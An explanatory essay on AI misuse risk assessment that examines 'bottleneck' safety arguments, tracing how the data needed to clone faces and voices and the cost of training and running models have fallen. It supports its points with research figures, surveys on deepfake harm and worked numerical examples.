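# Safety arguments that depend on scarce resources, and what happens when the scarcity ends

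## What it means for safety to depend on a scarce resource

People often judge whether a technology is safe from misuse by asking whether a wrongdoer could get the resources needed, such as data about the victim, computing power, specialist skill or time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, a primer for policymakers from the research organisation RAND, Helmus (2022) offered this kind of reassurance about deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered to show people doing or saying things they never did. Helmus wrote that amateurs could not make good deepfakes because this took expensive equipment, a lot of footage, skill and months of work.

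A bottleneck is a resource that an attacker needs and lacks. A bottleneck argument is the claim that a harm is unlikely because the people who want to cause it lack such a resource. Companies have adopted the idea in their safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 policy rates a model's cyber risk as "High" if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Applying such a rule requires some agreement on what a bottleneck is and how to tell when one is gone.

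### Four claims in one argument

Written out in full, a bottleneck argument makes four claims:

1. Need: the harm cannot happen without the resource.
2. Lack: the people who would cause the harm do not have it.
3. No substitute: nothing else they can get would do the same job.
4. Duration: all of this will stay true for the period in question.

The conclusion depends on all four, but the evidence tends to cover need and lack. Both concern the present, and people can check them by analyzing past attacks, looking up prices, or watching novices attempt a harmless version of the task. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. To find these stages, the Google DeepMind team studied detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts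 how many resources each stage of past attacks had taken compared with the others.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that that work counts a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the attack's estimated resources. Murray and colleagues put more weight on how likely each stage is to succeed, which they think carries over better from one kind of risk to another. The two measures can identify different bottlenecks. For example, a stage that takes 40 percent of the resources but always succeeds is a bottleneck only by the first measure, while one that takes few resources but fails 49 times in 50 is a bottleneck only by the second.

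Evidence that no substitute exists is much harder to find. That claim covers every route to the harm, including routes nobody has tried. Past attacks provide very little evidence about what attackers would have done without an easy route, because those who had one took it.

How long a resource will stay scarce is a forecast, which an observation made today cannot settle. Helmus acknowledged this problem by calling the obstacles to deepfakes "relatively time-bound". Anterola and colleagues go further and describe reassurance from a weakest link as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". Some safety analysts state such claims explicitly. An inability argument, for example, holds that an AI system is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes in this argument the premise that the system will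 stay too weak throughout its deployment.

More often the assumptions go unstated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for analysing misuse, the last of which is to state uncertainties and assumptions, and grades seven published analyses against them. Four of the seven omitted that last step. The seven were mostly warnings about risk, so leaving assumptions unstated is not limited to arguments that something is safe.

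### Terms for attackers, tools and comparisons

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. It specifies who "the people who would cause the harm" are in the claim that they lack the resource. A shortage of skilled programmers may stop a lone hacker, but it does not stop a state agency that employs hundreds. A bottleneck argument can therefore be sound for one threat model and unsound for another, and nobody can test it until the person making it names the attacker.

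Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as comparisons between people with access to an AI system and people with only a baseline, such as the internet. It matters whether the result is stated as a ratio or a difference. If a tool raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 5 percent, the uplift is fivefold, or four percentage points. A rise from 0.01 percent to 0.05 percent is also fivefold, but it adds only four successes in every 10,000 attempts.

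Rodriguez and colleagues use "uplift" more broadly. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A tool can provide a great deal of throughput uplift without teaching its user anything.

Marginal risk is the risk that a new system adds to what existing tools already allow. If a chatbot repeats alarming information from an encyclopedia, the marginal risk of that answer is close to zero. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline of existing tools, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

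A moving baseline can also hide a large change. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of completing some step by about 38 percent over the model before, together they raise it 25-fold, but an evaluator who compares each release only with the last will never see a large jump. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

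Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from colleagues. Reassurances about biological risk rely heavily on its scarcity, and specialists disagree about how much protection that provides. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, still counts non-experts' lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that a weapon requires such knowledge. They are disputing that the scarce resource is needed, which is usually the safest-looking claim in this kind of argument. If Brent and McKelvey are right, showing that novices lack tacit knowledge does not show that they cannot make a weapon.

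An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model only as an online service can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. If it discovers that it has removed a bottleneck, it can use these controls to restore it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because users can copy the weights, train them further and strip out the safeguards.

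### When every step has to succeed

The effect of losing one bottleneck depends on how the resources combine. Two simple models, both using only invented numbers, give quite different results.

In the first model an attack has three steps, and every one must succeed. The chances are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.5, so the chance of the whole is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or one in 200. The middle step is the bottleneck. If a new tool raises it to 0.5, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. The step became 25 times likelier to succeed, and so did the attack.

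In this model, doubling the probability of any step doubles the product, but the middle step, the bottleneck, could rise fiftyfold, while the outer steps can at most double. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so a tool that made both outer steps certain and left the middle one alone would bring the total only to 0.02. Anterola and colleagues draw the same lesson for biological risk, where very large uplift in gathering information may change little, but only while the physical steps stay hard.

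One mistake that makes the product too small is multiplying averages taken over a whole population. Suppose 2 people in 100 can do all three steps of some task and the other 98 can do none. Each step then has an average chance of success of 0.02, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.000008. The true share of people who can finish is 0.02, which is 2,500 times larger, because the people who can do the first step can also do the others. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by defining each chance as the chance that an attacker of a stated skill level succeeds, given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

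The other mistake is to overlook a second route. If a step has several possible routes, it fails only when all of them fail, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the routes' chances of failure. Give the middle step a second, independent route with a chance of 0.2, and it becomes

1 − (0.98 × 0.8) = 0.216.

The whole attack now has a 0.054 chance of success, almost eleven times the original figure, even though the original bottleneck is as tight as before. The original figure depended on the claim that nothing can replace the resource, and an analyst who enters a single small number for the step assumes this without noticing.

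### When the scarcest input sets the rate

The second model is about how many attacks a group can attempt. Suppose it has enough skilled labour for 10 attempts a year, enough money for 50 and enough computing power for 200. Every attempt uses all three, so the group makes 10, and more computing power would not raise that number. If a tool multiplies the labour a hundredfold, attempts rise only fivefold, to 50 a year, because money now sets the limit. Nineteenth-century agricultural scientists applied the same rule to crops. They held that growth depends on the nutrient in shortest supply, so adding more of a plentiful one does not help.

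Removing a bottleneck therefore has a different effect in each model. Where chances multiply, the attack's overall chance of success rises by the same factor as that of the improved step. In the scarcest-input model, the attack gains only until another input runs short, so the size of the gain depends on how much more the other inputs allow. If the money had covered only 11 attempts, the new tool would have made little difference.

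Most real threats involve both a scarcest input and multiplying steps. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The scarcest input determines the attempts, and the multiplying steps determine the chance of success. The following combines the two invented examples.

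| What changes | Attempts a year | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| The hard step rises from 0.02 to 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Labour rises from 10 to 1,000 attempts | 50 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Both | 50 | 0.125 | 6.25 |

The group's expected rate of success rises from one in twenty years to about one every two months. Neither the change in skill nor the change in labour would raise it nearly that much alone. An assessor who studied the two separately, and found each effect tolerable, could miss their combined effect.

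The table holds the number of attackers fixed, but when an attack gets easier, more people may also try it. In the cyber model that Anterola and colleagues build, AI leads less skilled people to attempt the hardest kinds of intrusion, and most of them fail. The number of successful attacks can therefore rise even as the success rate falls.

Economists apply the weakest-link picture to ordinary production. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI, because rapid growth requires automating nearly all of them, but may speed up the risks. An attacker's project stalls at its own weakest link, but the financial system the attacker wants to damage can fail when just one of its links breaks.

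### Four ways to lose a bottleneck

A bottleneck can disappear because the resource gets cheaper, the job needs less of it, something else replaces it, or someone supplies it as a service. In another hypothetical case, a job needs 1,000 units of a resource at $50 each, or $50,000 in total, and the attacker has $2,000.

If the price drops to $2, the attacker can pay. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main cyber danger of advanced AI as this kind of collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of money, time or expertise. The attacker can also pay if the price stays the same but a better method needs only 40 units. That change would show up in technical papers rather than price lists. The two changes can also combine. If the price and the number of units needed each fall fivefold, the bill comes to exactly $2,000, though neither change looks decisive alone.

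Replacement is different because the original resource may stay as scarce as ever. Software that does a specialist's work doesn't change the number of specialists, so anyone who counts them will still find them scarce. Anterola and colleagues expect some replacement of this kind in biology, where automation may turn physical obstacles into informational ones that AI can more easily help with.

A safety argument that relies on attackers lacking a resource can fail even if they never acquire it, because they can buy the result from someone who has it. For example, a seller could spend $50,000 once and sell the result to 1,000 customers for $100 each. The customers would still lack the $50,000, but that would no longer prevent them from attacking. A threat model therefore has to cover what attackers can rent or buy as well as what they own and know. Underground markets already offer ready-made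 AI tools to people who lack the skill to mount an attack unaided, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

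## Faces and voices: how much data about the target is needed

A forger needs recordings of a person to fake their face or voice. Film stars and politicians have left many hours of recordings in public, and for several years commentators treated the lack of such recordings as protection for most other people.

The early figures came from the press. In 2018, KQED's *Deepfakes*, a piece by the American public broadcaster NPR, described how a Reddit user had put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. Samantha Cole, the journalist who broke the story, explained that the software learned from hundreds of photos of one person and produced a video after a few hours. Actresses were easy targets because so many pictures of them existed. Forum users were already asking whether they could do the same to people they knew, using pictures from Facebook or Instagram, and Cole thought it "definitely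 possible, if you have enough images of someone". Private people were therefore safe only as long as the software needed a large number of images.

Analysts of disinformation made a more careful argument. In a 2020 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hwang distinguished crude deepfakes from those that a skilled group tailors to one operation. Hwang expected crude fakes to become easier to make but thought detection software could largely contain them. Hwang saw tailored fakes as the greater threat over time, and thought even a moderately funded campaign could get the ingredients for one. But the availability of data, the time needed to train a model and the wish to avoid being traced "will constrain how sophisticated actors use tailored deepfakes in practice". The executive summary gives no date for this forecast.

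Helmus drew on Hwang's work for the 2022 RAND primer and used a demanding example as the standard, a series of 2021 videos that seemed to show the actor Tom Cruise. Their makers trained a model on many hours of Cruise footage for two months, filmed an actor who could imitate Cruise's movements, and checked the result frame by frame. Helmus wrote that high-quality deepfakes required "many thousands" of images. An adversary could easily find that many of Cruise or Barack Obama, but perhaps not of less photographed people, such as intelligence agents. Helmus expected that a smartphone app would one day be enough, but didn't say when.

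Both analysts were mainly thinking of a foreign government or a political campaign that wants to deceive the public and fears getting caught. That threat model does not fit a man who wants to humiliate a former partner. He doesn't need a film-quality video, doesn't worry about economic sanctions, and may already have her pictures on his phone.

### The harm that the reassurances left out

Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the Conflict Studies Research Centre in Britain, went further than Hwang and called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". He reasoned that the public had heard so much about deepfakes that deepfakes could no longer fool anyone. Hwang's reasons for reassurance were that detection software improves as deepfakes multiply and that the large platforms were removing them. Deepfakes did play "little more than a cameo" in the 2020 elections, according to press coverage that CSET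 reproduced.

Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to Giles and Hwang published on Lawfare in 2020, pointed to a harm outside election campaigns. The company Deeptrace had counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them sexual. Of the sexual ones, 99 percent put women's faces into pornography without their consent. In April 2018 such a video of the journalist Rana Ayyub spread through India within 48 hours. Strangers sent her death and rape threats and published her home address. For weeks she could hardly eat or speak, and she stopped writing for months.

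Ayyub's case shows that the reassurances overestimated what a deepfake needs to cause harm. Hwang and Helmus asked what it would take to mislead the public and escape detection. But the video of Ayyub did its damage in two days, so software that exposed it a week later would have been too late. Viewers can also use such a video against the woman in it without believing it. Because Ayyub was a public figure, her case does not show that scarce data had stopped protecting private people.

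The Lawfare reply predicted that the tools would spread rapidly to a widening circle of "users—and abusers". It did not dispute that data was scarce, but its prediction implied that the scarcity would not offer protection for long. Research on voices and faces had already begun to support that view.

### Why strangers' data can replace the target's

A model that learns one woman's speech from nothing must learn how English sounds, where people pause, how a question differs from a statement, and what is peculiar to her voice. Nearly all of this is common to millions of speakers. A model that has already learned the common part from other people only has to learn what is peculiar to her, which takes far less data. The same holds for faces, because most of what a model must know about how a mouth opens or how light falls on a turning head does not depend on whose head it is.

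Speech research shows roughly how much this saves. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a model built for a single speaker could need about 20 hours of recordings, while a model trained jointly on 108 speakers needed about 20 minutes from each. The joint model used more speech in total, 36 hours, but one-sixtieth as much from each person. The team, from the Chinese company Baidu, then investigated how little speech it needed from a speaker who was not in the training data.

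The paper compares two methods of cloning a voice. Speaker adaptation trains the joint model further on samples of the new voice. Speaker encoding skips this extra training and instead uses a separate network to turn the samples into a short list of numbers that describes the speaker. The joint model then produces speech to fit that description.

The better method depended on how much data there was. Listeners rated naturalness on a five-point scale. With a single sample of the target, the better version of encoding scored 2.9 and the better version of adaptation 2.3. With ten samples, adaptation scored 3.2 and encoding 3.0. Adaptation by retraining the whole model adjusts about 25 million numbers, so it can capture details that extra samples reveal, whereas the encoder represents each voice with only 512. Encoding took a few seconds per voice, while retraining the whole model took up to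 five minutes.

Neither method came near real recordings, which scored 4.7. The clones did better on likeness. On a four-point similarity scale, listeners gave 1.5 to pairs of recordings from different people and 3.9 to pairs from the same person. Clones made from one sample scored 2.6 with either method, a little under halfway between the two. With ten samples, adaptation scored 3.2, about two thirds of the way. In 2018, a few samples were enough to reproduce a good part of a person's vocal identity, though the speech sounded artificial.

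Later systems used much more data from strangers and still less from the target. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. Once trained, VALL-E could imitate a new person's voice from a three-second recording.

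Imitating a face or voice still takes a large dataset, but developers now collect it once, from strangers, and then need very little data about each target. Private people lost protection because imitation came to require less data about them, so counting the photos and recordings they leave online would not have revealed the loss.

### Faces: from hundreds of photos to about twenty

Until 2019, the most realistic systems for generating a talking head needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs of the person, plus hours of computing. Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, reduced the data needed to a handful of pictures, or one picture for a rougher result.

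Researchers at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow trained a system on a large collection of videos of different people. In each round, the system received a few frames of one person and the positions of the eyes, mouth and other features in another frame of the same video, which it then had to reproduce. A second network scored the result on how real it looked and how well it matched the pose. Once the system had learned the general task of turning a few pictures into a likeness in a new pose, it needed only brief extra training for a new face.

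Zakharov and colleagues showed people three pictures of the same person, two real and one generated, and asked them to find the fake. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. People found the fake 43 percent of the time when the system had worked from one picture of the target, 39 percent with eight pictures, and 33 percent with 32, which is no better than guessing.

The experiment also shows roughly how much the data on other people mattered. A version trained on about a tenth as many videos did far worse. People identified its fakes 62 percent of the time when it had one picture of the target and 61 percent when it had 32. One picture of the target and a large collection of videos of other people worked better than 32 pictures and a small collection. The collections also differed in resolution and frame rate, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap is wide.

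The perfect score applied only to small still images, 224 pixels high, with poses taken from footage of the target. When Zakharov and colleagues used another person's facial movements to drive the likeness, it no longer quite resembled the target, and the system could not control where the eyes looked. These are serious limits for a forger, who usually wants to show the target doing something that somebody else acted out.

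Five years later, hobbyists were making likenesses in large numbers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two websites where people share open-weight image models. Many of these models are variants that someone made by training a general image model a little further to depict one particular person. One of the sites had 34,439 variants whose creators had tagged them as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. In December 2024 alone, creators uploaded almost 2,400 more.

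The creators of many variants said they had used as few as 20 images, although some of the most popular variants used about 200. Guidance on the site suggested 20 to 30, and a consumer-grade computer could do the training. These figures are all claims by creators and tutorials. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they did not measure how good a likeness 20 training images can give. The download numbers suggest that many people found the results worth having.

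The researchers went through 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand. They judged that 2,083 depicted identifiable people, and 96 percent of those variants depicted women. (Deeptrace's 96 percent was the share of deepfake videos that were sexual.) They found no sign in the descriptions that anyone had consented. Most of the popular targets were famous, but more than 1,000 of the "celebrity" variants carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

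That person is a single example, so we can't infer from it how common private targets are. Counting public uploads is also a poor way to find them, because someone who makes a model of a classmate has little reason to publish it under the label "celebrity". The study also did not cover models that people keep to themselves or share in closed groups.

Anyone who downloads a finished variant needs no data about the target. The tagged variants averaged about 430 downloads each, so one person's small collection of pictures could serve hundreds of others who had none. A few creators supplied many of the variants, including one who uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 creators shared only one.

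### Voices: from hours to seconds

For voices, the quality of the data used to be a barrier as well as the quantity. Speech systems learned from clean studio recordings, which few people outside broadcasting have made. Jung and Kim (2020), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Low-Quality Samples*, mention an earlier attempt to reproduce Obama's voice from about three hours of poor recordings found online. They tried to do it with six samples, about 30 seconds in all. They report that the overall quality of the resulting speech was low, and only six people judged it, three of them native English speakers. The test showed little more than that half a minute of imperfect audio carries usable information about a voice.

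Three years later, Wang and colleagues got much better results from three seconds of speech. Their system converts sound into a sequence of codes and predicts the next codes, as a language model predicts the next word. Given a short recording and a new sentence, it produces the sentence in a matching voice, without further training. Listeners rated the similarity of its speech to the real speaker at 4.4 out of 5. Other recordings of the real speaker got 4.5, and the best earlier system got 3.5.

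That was for audiobook readers. On a second set of speakers, with more varied accents, the new system scored 3.8 and real recordings scored 4.3. Its speech was about as natural as the real recordings, but some of those were noisy, which made them easier to match. Only 12 listeners judged naturalness, and only six judged similarity. The system also sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. A successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), was the first system to reach parity with human speech for speakers outside its training data.

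Wang and colleagues chose to test three-second recordings, and longer ones gave closer matches. Their system's similarity score, computed by software on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.38 with three seconds of audio to 0.48 with ten. Scores for genuine recordings also rose, from 0.55 to 0.62, which suggests that the software works better on longer clips. Some of the apparent benefit of more data may therefore come from the scoring.

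Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, found that similarity to the target speaker improved with the length of the voice sample up to about four seconds, then levelled off. With samples shorter than two seconds, similarity dropped sharply. They suspect that the component that describes the speaker fails on such short clips, and that the part that generates the sound is capable of more.

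Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, got a different result for a Turkish system that their company sells. Similarity was 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute or more, the speech itself broke down. The comparison covered only four speakers, and in both studies software, not listeners, scored the likeness. The studies also used different systems, languages and scoring methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that no single number of seconds applies to voice cloning in general.

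The trade-off that Arık and colleagues described in 2018 also still holds. Saygili and colleagues offer an instant clone, which uses a short recording without extra training, and a second kind that is trained further on one to five minutes of speech. In a test with four speakers, the extra training raised average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77. Someone with only a few seconds of audio online can therefore still be copied, but less exactly than someone with several minutes.

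### Enough for what?

The published figures refer to quite different products and tests.

| Source | What it covers | Data about the target | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQED, 2018 | Face-swapped video | Hundreds of photos | A journalist's description |
| Zakharov and colleagues, 2019 | Small still images of a talking head | 1 to 32 pictures | Viewers no better than chance with 32 |
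| Helmus, 2022 | High-quality video | "Many thousands" of images | Prominent examples |
| Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 | Still images | 20 to 200 images | Creators' statements and download counts |
| Arık and colleagues, 2018 | Speech | 1 to 10 samples | Listeners: fair likeness, artificial sound |
| Jung and Kim, 2020 | Speech | About 30 seconds | Six listeners: low quality |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Speech | 3 seconds | Listeners: close to real recordings |
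| Mikheev and colleagues, 2026 | Speech | Little gain beyond 4 seconds | Software score |
| Saygili and colleagues, 2026 | Speech | Best at 20 to 30 seconds | Software score, four speakers |

The figures for faces do not fall steadily, because the standard of the deepfakes being described rose. The number of pictures in Helmus's 2022 primer is at least ten times that in Cole's 2018 press report, but Cole was describing what hobbyists could make in an afternoon, while Helmus was describing some of the best deepfakes in existence.

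Still images and video are not directly comparable either. A video has to preserve the likeness while the head turns and the mouth moves, and each frame has to fit the one before, so the 20 pictures that are enough for a convincing still image may not be enough for a convincing video. The figures for voices are easier to compare because each system produces speech, but the tests behind them range from six listeners to a software score.

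A forger with too few pictures of the target can still make a fake, but it will be worse, whereas a shortage of some other resources would prevent the attack entirely. The bottleneck argument therefore has to specify how good the fake must be, which depends on its use. A video that must survive days of scrutiny by journalists needs far more data than an image passed around a school.

### Was the 2022 reassurance already out of date?

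Helmus's figure of "many thousands" was reasonable as a description of the best deepfake videos made by 2022. The reassurance looks outdated because Zakharov and colleagues had fooled viewers with 32 pictures three years earlier, but Helmus was writing about high-quality video, and the 2019 system had matched reality only in small still images. That system also lost some of the likeness when someone else supplied the movements, as the actor did in the Cruise videos.

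The Cruise example was already weak evidence that less photographed people were safe, because a malicious user could do harm with fakes far below the quality of the best videos. Helmus's primer described a website that turned uploaded photos, mostly of women, into fake nudes, and a service that animated photographs of dead relatives, of whom families rarely have thousands of pictures. Neither service produced anything like the Cruise videos, but the fake nudes could still hurt people.

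The error was to assume that faking any potential victim would take as much data as the most impressive example of the technology. Research from 2019 gave some warning of this by showing that the number of pictures needed of a person depended heavily on how much a model had learned from other people, though it did not prove that anyone could fake a video of a private person. Nothing suggested that developers would run short of data on other people.

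Helmus warned that the obstacles were temporary, but did not say which would disappear first or mention that some kinds of fake already needed little data.

### Private people as targets

Reports of voice fraud against people with no public profile predate the primer. In a 2019 case that Helmus recounts, the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the parent company. In another, from 2020, a Philadelphia man sent $9,000 to a stranger because he believed he had heard his son say he was in jail and needed a lawyer.

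Both men may have been right that software produced the voice, but the accounts rest on allegations, and the caller may have been a human impostor on a bad line. If the calls did involve cloning, the callers either had more than half a minute of audio, from which Jung and Kim were getting poor results at the time, or did not need a good copy. The calls would then show how little quality a fraud can require, since a father who thinks his son is in jail is not listening for flaws in the voice.

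The listener tests are limited evidence about fraud, because the people who rated VALL-E's speech were listening for naturalness and likeness, while a victim hears one voice, usually over the phone, and has no reason to think about speech synthesis. Ratings close to those of real recordings suggest that people will seldom detect a good clone from the voice alone. They do not show how many people would send money, which also depends on the caller's story and on whether the victim calls back to check.

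Hawkins and colleagues cite broader evidence on sexual deepfakes. In surveys, 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake image. They also cite an estimate that 99 percent of sexual deepfakes target girls and women. Most of these victims are not film stars, and few could have left "many thousands" of images for a stranger to collect.

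Neither survey measures how many students were victims. In a school of 1,000 students, one incident that 150 of them hear about would produce the American figure, although only one student was a victim. The word "experienced" could cover seeing or receiving an image as well as appearing in one. The surveys do show that sexual deepfakes have reached ordinary schools, where the people depicted are known mainly to their classmates.

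It is harder to say how much of this harm the falling need for data caused. People made fake nudes with photo-editing software long before image models existed, so part of the harm would have happened anyway. Forgers also came to need less skill and computing power over the same period, and the surveys cannot separate these causes.

Uploads of "celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, when a new open-weight image model came out. By December, 44 percent of the small add-ons that users on one site had trained for that model depicted identifiable people. The supply of photographs cannot have changed much in August, so the jump probably came from the new model, which gave better pictures and was cheaper to customise.

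If the amount of data a forger needs now depends on developers' general models, control over those models matters more than how many pictures a person has posted. Saygili and colleagues require a voice's owner to read out a random sentence before they train the more exact kind of clone. For an instant clone, they accept the user's own statement that the speaker has consented. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces neither requirement.

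## Computing power: training costs and open models

The general models that made faces and voices easy to imitate were expensive to train, and the most capable AI models cost far more. People often find this reassuring because, if training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few large companies and governments can have one, and regulators can watch them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for rules built on this idea. Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and the models people can train with less must not be dangerous.

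Both conditions are about training, but Barnett also points out that a model that takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. High training costs therefore only stop attackers who have to train the model themselves.

### GPT-2: a six-month head start

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work, but expected its approach to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give others time to discuss the risks.

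The first public copy of the full-size GPT-2 took six months. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided for free. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy that summer but decided not to publish it. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so access to enough chips did not guarantee success. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

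Today the cost would hardly deter anyone. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 he spent about $73 to train a model that slightly outscored GPT-2, using one rented machine for three hours. The price had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this kind of spread with a two-stage model of how money becomes performance. A developer first buys computing operations, and the number each dollar buys depends on the price and speed of chips. The training algorithm then turns those operations into performance. Cheaper chips or better algorithms therefore increase the performance a developer gets per dollar.

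Improvements that make training cheaper have two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. The biggest spenders can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones become available to more people.

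An invented example shows both effects. Suppose each year a dollar spent on training achieves what four dollars did the year before. A dangerous capability, X, costs $64 million to reach in year 0, and a more advanced one, Y, always costs 16 times as much as X. Three developers each have a fixed budget for a training run.

| Developer | Budget | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $64 million | Year 0 | Year 2 |
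| Mid-sized company | $4 million | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| Small group | $16,000 | Year 6 | Year 8 |

By year 2 the cost of X has fallen to $4 million, so the company can afford it (the access effect). In the same year the laboratory's $64 million buys what about $1 billion would have bought in year 0, which is enough for Y (the performance effect). The small group can't afford X until year 6, when it costs a little under $16,000.

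The company stays two years behind the laboratory, and the group stays six years behind. These delays depend on how far apart the budgets are and how fast costs fall. If costs fell tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the company would be about 1.2 years behind and the group about 3.6. In this model, the high cost of training delays the spread of X but does not prevent it.

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and developers can use only models they train themselves. The first two probably lead them to underestimate the delays, because the leading companies have increased their spending over time and can keep their best methods secret.

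New methods may also help small developers less than large ones, even when everyone knows about them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the estimated gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes progress so far as favoring large scales. The cost of training GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell more slowly than most estimates for AI as a whole would suggest, which is consistent with this pattern.

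Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once the leading developers reach it, the others can catch up. The ceiling may be low for some harmful tasks, such as phone fraud with a cloned voice.

### How fast costs are falling

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability vary widely. Barnett cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a wider range, from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls its method "quite unreliable" because there is so little data. Cheaper hardware reduces the cost of training by a further factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

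The uncertainty matters a great deal over a few years. Hardware gains aside, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $3.7 million in three years if the computing requirement fell 3-fold a year, $100,000 if it fell 10-fold, and less than $500 if it fell 60-fold. Nearly all individuals would still be unable to afford $3.7 million, but almost anyone could afford $500.

The cost of using a model is better documented, because companies publish their prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The research group Epoch AI, which published their work, reports that the price fell 13-fold a year on average. The rate was 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Prices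 fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate dropped to 4.7-fold two years later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu's price index, built from more than 21,000 posted prices and adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models generate much more text before they answer. The annual rate of decline in the index also changed substantially when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

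Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow whichever model does a fixed job most cheaply. An attacker with one fixed job can also pick the cheapest model that is good enough, so their faster rate is probably more relevant to misuse. But a benchmark question is much simpler than most attacks, and the cost of long, open-ended work may be falling more slowly.

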